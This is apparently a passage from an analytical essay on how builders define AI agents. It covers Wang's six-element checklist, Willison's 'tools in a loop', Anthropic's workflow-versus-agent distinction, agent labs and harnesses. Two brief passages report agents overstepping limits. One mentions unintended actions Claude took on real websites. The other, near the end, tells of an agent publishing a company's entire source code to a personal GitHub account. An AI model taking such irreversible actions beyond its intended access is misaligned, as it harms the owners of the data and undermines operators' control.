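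Counting the words people used gives a different result. Of those 34 replies, eight mention planning, and none of the eight is in the multi-step group. Only three mention memory, fewer than the four in the group about acting for a user, so on this count memory should probably be last. Ranking by likes would change the order again. Jeffries's reply on long-running work had 175 likes and Chase's on control flow had 158, while Roman Pshichenko's reply on trust, which Wang quotes in his essay, had none. Likes partly measure how many people saw a reply, and Willison complained early on that few people were voting.

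None of these counts is conclusive, because Gemini chose quotations to illustrate its groups and didn't sort every reply. A better study would have at least two people label all the replies independently, allow several labels for each reply, and report how often the labellers agreed. One reader's judgement is enough for a useful list of themes but is weak support for ranking them, though Wang did call his order rough.

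### Definition, survey or checklist?

Wang's slides suggest a good test for any definition of an agent, which is whether it includes systems that everyone agrees are agents. His examples were Code Interpreter, Deep Research and Operator. Code Interpreter is a ChatGPT feature that writes and runs code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It was also simonw's usual test case of a model that uses tools in a loop to try to achieve a goal. It doesn't need long-term memory or an editable plan, and it has little authority because it works on uploaded files inside a sandbox. If all six elements were necessary, Code Interpreter would not count as an agent, even though it is one of Wang's own examples.

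The keynote's version of the list is the better survey of usage because it stays close to what people wrote. Wang hoped to cover how "every serious party" defines "agent", but even this version relies on replies from a narrow group, mostly Willison's followers and others who build with language models. Willison notes that people outside that field often mean something else, such as a replacement for a member of staff.

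The six also omit feedback from the environment, which many of the replies include. In a passage Willison quotes in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, Anthropic calls it crucial for an agent to get "ground truth" at each step, for instance from running code. In the discount job, the test output after each edit provides this. Wang mentions environments under intent, as places to run evals, but an eval can simply judge the finished work, while feedback changes what the agent does next. A commenter on Willison's file thought the groups also omitted boundaries and security. Wang's slides do cover security, at the top of a page of bonus advice.

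Wang mostly used the six elements as a design checklist. "You can FEEL when an agent forgets one of these 6 things," he wrote. He offered no experiment to support this, such as removing one element at a time and measuring the results. But the discount job suggests that the checklist is useful. A developer who asks how the agent will know it has succeeded, or what it may do without permission, will probably avoid some expensive mistakes.

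The checklist would do harm if builders took it as an instruction to make six separate components. Wang gave a reason not to in his talk at the June 2025 World's Fair, where he pointed to Anthropic's strong result on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, using only a simple scaffold (the code around the model) (AI Engineer, 2025). If a good model can plan a small repair without a separate planning system, adding one only creates something else that can break.

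### Do memory and planning reduce to tools?

Several of the six elements might be tools under other names, as Willison argues about memory. The program sends each tool call and its result back to the model as part of the conversation, so the loop already provides short-term memory. For long-term memory, he thinks the most promising method is extra tools that save and retrieve information.

Planning can work the same way. Weng describes a method called LLM+P, in which the model translates a problem into a formal planning language, a conventional planning program solves it, and the model translates the answer back. The planner here is an outside tool. In a reasoning model, most of the planning happens in the model's own output, so planning is more accurately described as part of the model.

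Wang anticipated the objection. He accepted that memory, planning and authorisation can all exist "at the tool layer", but replied that they have special roles in agent engineering and deserve much more care. That leaves a claim about where builders should direct their attention rather than how they should implement these elements.

It has some support as a claim about attention. Anthropic's research agent, which Willison also describes, saves its plan to memory because the system cuts off conversations longer than 200,000 tokens. The tool for saving text is simple, but knowing to save the plan, and doing so in time, takes more thought. The coding agent has a similar problem, because its note about the database will mislead it if the shop later changes how its tests run.

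### Authority beyond the tool list

A developer can enforce some limits on an agent's authority through its tools, for example by giving it no way to merge code. But coding agents often have a general tool for running commands, and the same tool that runs a test can delete files. Whether the agent should run a command depends on what the developer asked for, which a list of available tools doesn't include.

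Another difficulty is that tighter control over an agent's authority can mean less memory. Willison found the first version of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, understandably cautious, since it often asked for confirmation and let the user take over to enter card details. He advised starting a fresh session for each task, supplying payment details only at the checkout and wiping the session straight afterwards. This limits what the agent can do with someone's money, but it also removes anything useful the agent could have remembered. Wang's list doesn't discuss such trade-offs between elements.

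Authority also raises the question of who is responsible. Pshichenko's full reply gives the example of a government that will have to answer for its agent's actions. Willison argues that only people can be held accountable, because an AI agent can't take responsibility for what it did. If the coding agent's repair overcharges customers, the developer and the colleagues who approved it will have to explain why. This is a good reason to leave the merge to them, even when the agent is usually right.

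Later events support Wang's view that authority needs more attention. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, with minimal real-world impact. In July 2026, Latent Space still described how much control agents should have as a key point of tension in AI engineering. It reported that many leading engineers were putting themselves in an "outer loop", where they oversee largely autonomous work without approving each step. For the discount repair, an engineer would read the pull request and leave the individual edits to the agent.

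## How do other builders define agents, and how has Wang responded?

When Wang published his six elements in spring 2025, builders already had a simpler distinction from Anthropic. In the December 2024 essay *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang used "agentic systems" as the general term and divided these systems by who decides the next step. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the path in advance, while in an agent, the model chooses steps and tools as it goes. Willison (2024), in a blog post with the same title, welcomed the essay for defining its terms, because most people who talked about agents assumed that everyone else shared their definition.

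Suppose a shop uses a model to answer complaints. A workflow might sort each message by topic, look up the order and draft a reply, always in that sequence. It will probably handle late parcels. But if a customer paid twice for a parcel that went to an old address, nobody may have written a step for that. An agent could check the payment records, then the courier's, and decide what to do based on what it finds.

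A developer can usually tell which kind of system it is by reading the code, and the kind of system affects the cost. According to Anthropic figures that Willison quotes, agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many. Early versions of Anthropic's research system also made odd decisions, such as starting 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Anthropic therefore advises builders to use the simplest design that works and to save agents for jobs that need the flexibility.

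### A line or a scale?

Routers, in which a model reads a message and picks one of two fixed paths, make it hard to draw a strict line between agents and other systems. Anthropic classes routing as a workflow. But in LangChain's *What is an agent?*, Harrison Chase defined an agent as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". A router does this once, so it fits the definition, though Chase admitted that few people would call it an agent. He preferred AI researcher Andrew Ng's suggestion to stop arguing about which systems are true agents and treat being "agentic" as a matter of degree.

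On Chase's scale, a router is near the bottom. A system is more agentic if the model also decides whether to continue or stop, and much more so if it builds new tools and remembers them, as Voyager did in Minecraft. The scale is useful for planning how to test and run a system. Chase recommended testing a highly agentic system several times, because randomness compounds over many steps, and checking the steps as well as the final answer. Users will also want to interrupt it partway through. Chase had a commercial reason to stress these needs, since LangChain makes tools for building and monitoring such systems, but a fixed three-step script clearly needs less testing and oversight.

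The scale has no unit of measurement, though. One program might let a model choose two hundred times which file to read next, while another lets it decide once whether to pay a large invoice. The first is more agentic by number of decisions, but most companies would worry more about the second.

The disagreement became heated in April 2025, when OpenAI published a guide to building agents. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Chase (2025) wrote that part of the guide had initially angered him, and that he hated discussing whether something is an agent. Nearly all the agentic systems he saw in production combined workflows and agents. A builder can, for example, replace each model call in a fixed workflow with an agent. Chase thought a plain loop of tool calls would be enough mainly where someone had trained the model on that task, as OpenAI had for Deep Research. He expected most companies'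 work to be too specific for a model to have been trained on it.

Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph* (2025) described two camps, "Big Model" and "Big Workflows". The Big Model camp had seen a single new model make hundreds of hours of hand-tuned workflow worthless. Hyung Won Chung, an OpenAI researcher, argued that extra structure helps at first but holds a system back as models improve. In favor of workflows, AlphaCodium, a coding workflow released in January 2024, was still adding value after o1 appeared. Latent Space concluded "Workflows AND Agents, not OR" and found Chase's position hard to dispute. That seems right as engineering advice, but it doesn't identify which parts of a workflow will survive the next model, which is what a builder most needs to know.

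### AI News loses its label

Wang soon had to apply the distinction to his own newsletter, AI News. In his June 2025 talk at the World's Fair, *Designing AI-Intensive Applications*, he said that Soumith Chintala, who led the machine learning library PyTorch, had told him he enjoyed the newsletter but didn't consider it an agent. Wang resisted at first, then agreed that it was a workflow. He had still credited the newsletter to "research agents" in January, but by September he was describing it as "99% curated by LLMs".

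AI News had more than 70,000 readers by then, and none of them lost anything when Wang changed the label. He also admitted that he didn't use all of his own IMPACT vocabulary to build it. So he proposed a different question, which was how much valuable AI output a person gets for a given amount of human input. His slide gave these ratios:

| Product | Human input to AI output | What happens |
|---|---|---|
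| Copilot | 1:0.5 | A programmer types a few characters and gets a completion |
| ChatGPT | 1:1 | A question gets an answer |
| Reasoning models, simple agents and workflows | 1:10 | One request starts a longer piece of work |
| Deep Research and NotebookLM | 1:10,000 | One request produces a long report or an audio discussion |
| Ambient agents | 0:1 | The system acts without a new request |

The figures are illustrations that Wang didn't measure, and he didn't say what the unit was, which matters a lot. If the unit is words, a 10,000-word report scores higher than the one correct number the user needed. Wang specified "valuable" output, but the ratio includes no way to judge value or account for harmful output.

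It also leaves out the work that comes after the request. If someone spends five minutes asking for a report and two hours checking its sources, the human input is 125 minutes. In 2023 Wang valued automation for the time it frees, and by that reasoning the two hours should count. Counting the human input for ambient agents as zero makes the ratio infinite for any output, so an agent that sends one useful alert a year does as well as one that sends ten a day. The input also isn't zero, since somebody had to set the agent up and give it access to their accounts.

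Wang then turned AI News into a general pattern called SPADE, for sync, plan, analyse, deliver and evaluate. He had noticed that he had written almost the same program three times, for Discord, Reddit and Twitter. The program collects the day's posts (sync) and divides them into jobs, which models process in parallel (plan). It then reduces the partial results to one, summarising the summaries if necessary (analyse). Finally, it delivers the newsletter and evaluates it, perhaps with another model as the judge. Wang imagined applications that use this pattern to make thousands of model calls for one purpose.

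SPADE is a workflow by Anthropic's test, and a workflow suits a job that uses the same sources every day. But a program that follows SPADE strictly can't detect that the main story is missing and search elsewhere. Evaluating the newsletter after delivery is also risky, because it can improve the next issue but mistakes in the current one will already have reached readers. Anyone sending out medical or financial information should check it before delivery.

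### Tools in a loop

At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Willison heard speaker after speaker use the word "agents" without defining it, until Hannah Moran said in a workshop that agents are "models using tools in a loop". In September, Willison settled on a slightly longer definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal matters because it gives the loop a stopping point. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because in some systems another model sets it.

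Willison defends the definition mostly as an aid to communication, since he thought enough technical people now meant the same thing by "agent". The word has been hard to define since at least 1994, when the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge repeated Carl Hewitt's remark that "what is an agent?" was an embarrassing question for people who studied agents. Willison's definition is also compatible with Anthropic's essay, which, as Chase points out, later describes agents as models that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback.

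The definition is easy to test on real programs. *You Should Write An Agent*, a tutorial from the hosting company Fly.io, builds a chat program in fifteen lines. The program has a loop but no tools, so it doesn't qualify as an agent until the tutorial adds a tool. BabyAGI's first version doesn't qualify either, because it also lacks tools. Willison left memory out of the definition because he thinks the loop and its tools already supply it.

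A definition this short doesn't cover how capable or trustworthy an agent is. In May 2026 Willison quoted Boris Mann's remark that "11 AI agents" is about as informative as "11 browser tabs".

OpenAI defines an AI agent by its result, as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". According to Willison (2025), Wang found this definition on 6 October 2025 in the press pack for the company's DevDay conference. Chase had called a similar sentence in OpenAI's guide vague, and Willison complained that the company was making the term more confusing. OpenAI had also named a browser automation feature "ChatGPT agent", while its software library for agents was close to the idea of tools in a loop.

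OpenAI's definition has advantages. It addresses whether someone has to watch the system, which matters to a manager who wants to hand over expense claims and may not care how the system works inside. The phrase "on behalf of the user" also includes delegated authority, which Willison's definition omits. But OpenAI's definition is too broad. A spam filter works independently on behalf of its user, and so does AI News, which would then count as an agent after all.

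### A decade away, or already here

Later that October, Willison and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached apparently opposite conclusions because they defined agents differently. Willison accepted 2025 as the year of agents. The next day, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "year of agents" would more likely be a decade.

Karpathy had in mind an agent like an employee or intern, which would need to use a computer competently and remember what people told it from one job to the next. He thought solving all the problems would take about ten years. Willison agreed that agents of this kind weren't coming in 2025, but he used "agents" to mean coding agents that run tools in a loop, which were already in use. Most of what the two men said could therefore be true.

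Karpathy had found Claude Code and Codex "net unhelpful" when he wrote nanochat, a compact program for training a chat model. He said they were good at routine code but kept misreading his because it departed from the conventions they had learned from the internet. Both tools fit Willison's definition, so agreeing on that definition would not settle Karpathy's complaint, which was about how well such agents worked on unusual code.

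### Wang joins an agent company

In *Cognition*, an essay on his personal site, Wang gave his reasons for joining Cognition, the maker of Devin, in September 2025. Most of Smol AI, his small company, went with him. He said he was betting on Cognition despite its steep rise in value, to about $10 billion, and promised to keep AI Engineer and Latent Space independent. He also wrote that "we've never actually said what my role is". Among other things, he wanted to fix the way Cognition told its story, which he thought was holding back recruitment and sales.

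Wang's role at Cognition is still not entirely clear. In April 2026, Unsupervised Learning's *Has AI Infra Stabilized, FM Vibe Shift* introduced him as an "operator at Cognition". A month later he called himself an adviser, though he also said he had worked on some of its models. Either way, he has an interest in persuading people that companies like Cognition add something the model makers can't easily copy.

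That interest is relevant to his comments on loops. In the same essay, he called "LLM in a Loop" an oversimplification. He thought developers habitually underestimated the "remaining 10%" that separates a loop from a product like Devin, such as connections to a customer's other software and the security checks that large companies demand. He wasn't replying to Willison, whose definition doesn't imply that good agents are easy to build. Armin Ronacher, a programmer outside Cognition, supports the point about difficulty in Willison's *Agent design is still hard* (2025). He says that the basic design is just a loop, but that models and tools differ enough for builders to need their own code around it.

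Wang developed the argument that November in Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis*. He distinguished "model labs", which mainly research and sell models, from "agent labs", which mainly research and sell agents, such as Cursor, Perplexity, Sierra and Cognition. He described real agents as bundles of a model, a prompt, memories, tools, planning, orchestration and "auth" (checks on identity or permission). Unlike IMPACT, this list includes the model, but it leaves out intent and the evals that went with it.

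If an agent is a bundle, a company that is best at only one part may not make the best agent. Wang also cited an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used just 28% of its computing power to run its models, which he took as a sign that OpenAI put research before products. Customers had more good models to choose from and would pay someone to pick and combine them. Agent labs could also further train a model with freely available weights for their own field. He thought they focused more on speed and human control, while model labs tried to make agents run longer on their own.

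Claude Code and Codex are an obvious problem for Wang's thesis about agent labs, because model labs make them. Wang called them "Agent Labs within Model Labs", which makes the thesis hard to refute, because an agent lab has still won if Anthropic's coding agent beats everyone else's. He discussed how the distinction might break down, for example if those teams became so important that the labs kept separate models for them. In September he had also admitted that he had no great answer to "what if OpenAI does this?" The category is convenient for his employer, Cognition, which calls itself "The Independent Agent Lab" in *More Devins in More Places*.

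### From agents to harnesses

In the April 2026 episode, also published by Latent Space (2026), Wang said he had become more optimistic about open models and adapting models to special purposes. Both changes favour agent labs. He had also become more convinced that the best agent startups behave very differently from the typical AI company.

Wang made the full case in Singapore on 16 May, in a talk that *The Year of the Harness, Decoded* (2026) transcribes. A harness is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and permissions. Wang called 2026 the year of deploying agents and credited Karpathy with the phrase "decade of agents". Karpathy had meant that useful digital employees were ten years off, but Wang used the phrase to mean that after a decade of scaling up models, companies would spend the next one building harnesses and putting agents to work.

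His best evidence came from failures. In one incident, agents working in parallel interfered with each other because they shared a cache. In another, an agent that no longer had to ask for approval published a company's entire source code to a personal GitHub account, because someone had mixed up the access credentials. Putting an agent in a container, a standard way of packaging software to run separately, would not have been enough to prevent this. Wang argued that each session needs its own boundaries and identity, with no more access than the job requires. A better model might make such accidents rarer, but it still shouldn't be given the wrong credentials.

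"I'm not here to talk about Cognition," Wang told the audience, but he recommended its playbooks, templates that tell many agents how to do a large job. He thought one playbook could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but he did not compare results with and without them. Playbooks put fixed structure back around the agents. He also said that when a bank has two million lines of undocumented code, the AI should write the documentation first and then use it to move the code to a newer system. This is close to the mixture of workflow and agent that Chase had recommended.

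Wang conceded in the talk that model labs and agent labs were moving into each other's business. Later that month, Latent Space's *All Model Labs are now Agent Labs* (2026) went further. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that the model alone was no longer the product, and even DeepSeek was forming a harness team. Latent Space warned that a lab could train a model and a harness together until the model worked well only inside the lab's own agent. Independent companies such as Cognition could still buy access to the model, but it would be worth much less to them.

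By summer the harness had become a main subject at Wang's conference. Latent Space's *5 Trends That Defined AI Engineering at World's Fair 2026* (2026) reported a shift from agents to the systems around them, and compared Lilian Weng's 2023 guide with her new essay on harness engineering. Wang published the report but didn't write it, and his opening note thanks "Richard" for covering the event while he ran it, so its opinions aren't necessarily his. The speakers didn't all share them. In a debate on whether agents could manage loops by themselves, Dex Horthy of HumanLayer said the hype was "outrunning the discipline". Geoffrey Huntley, who had popularised one such loop, worried that people would return the next year saying their loops had failed.
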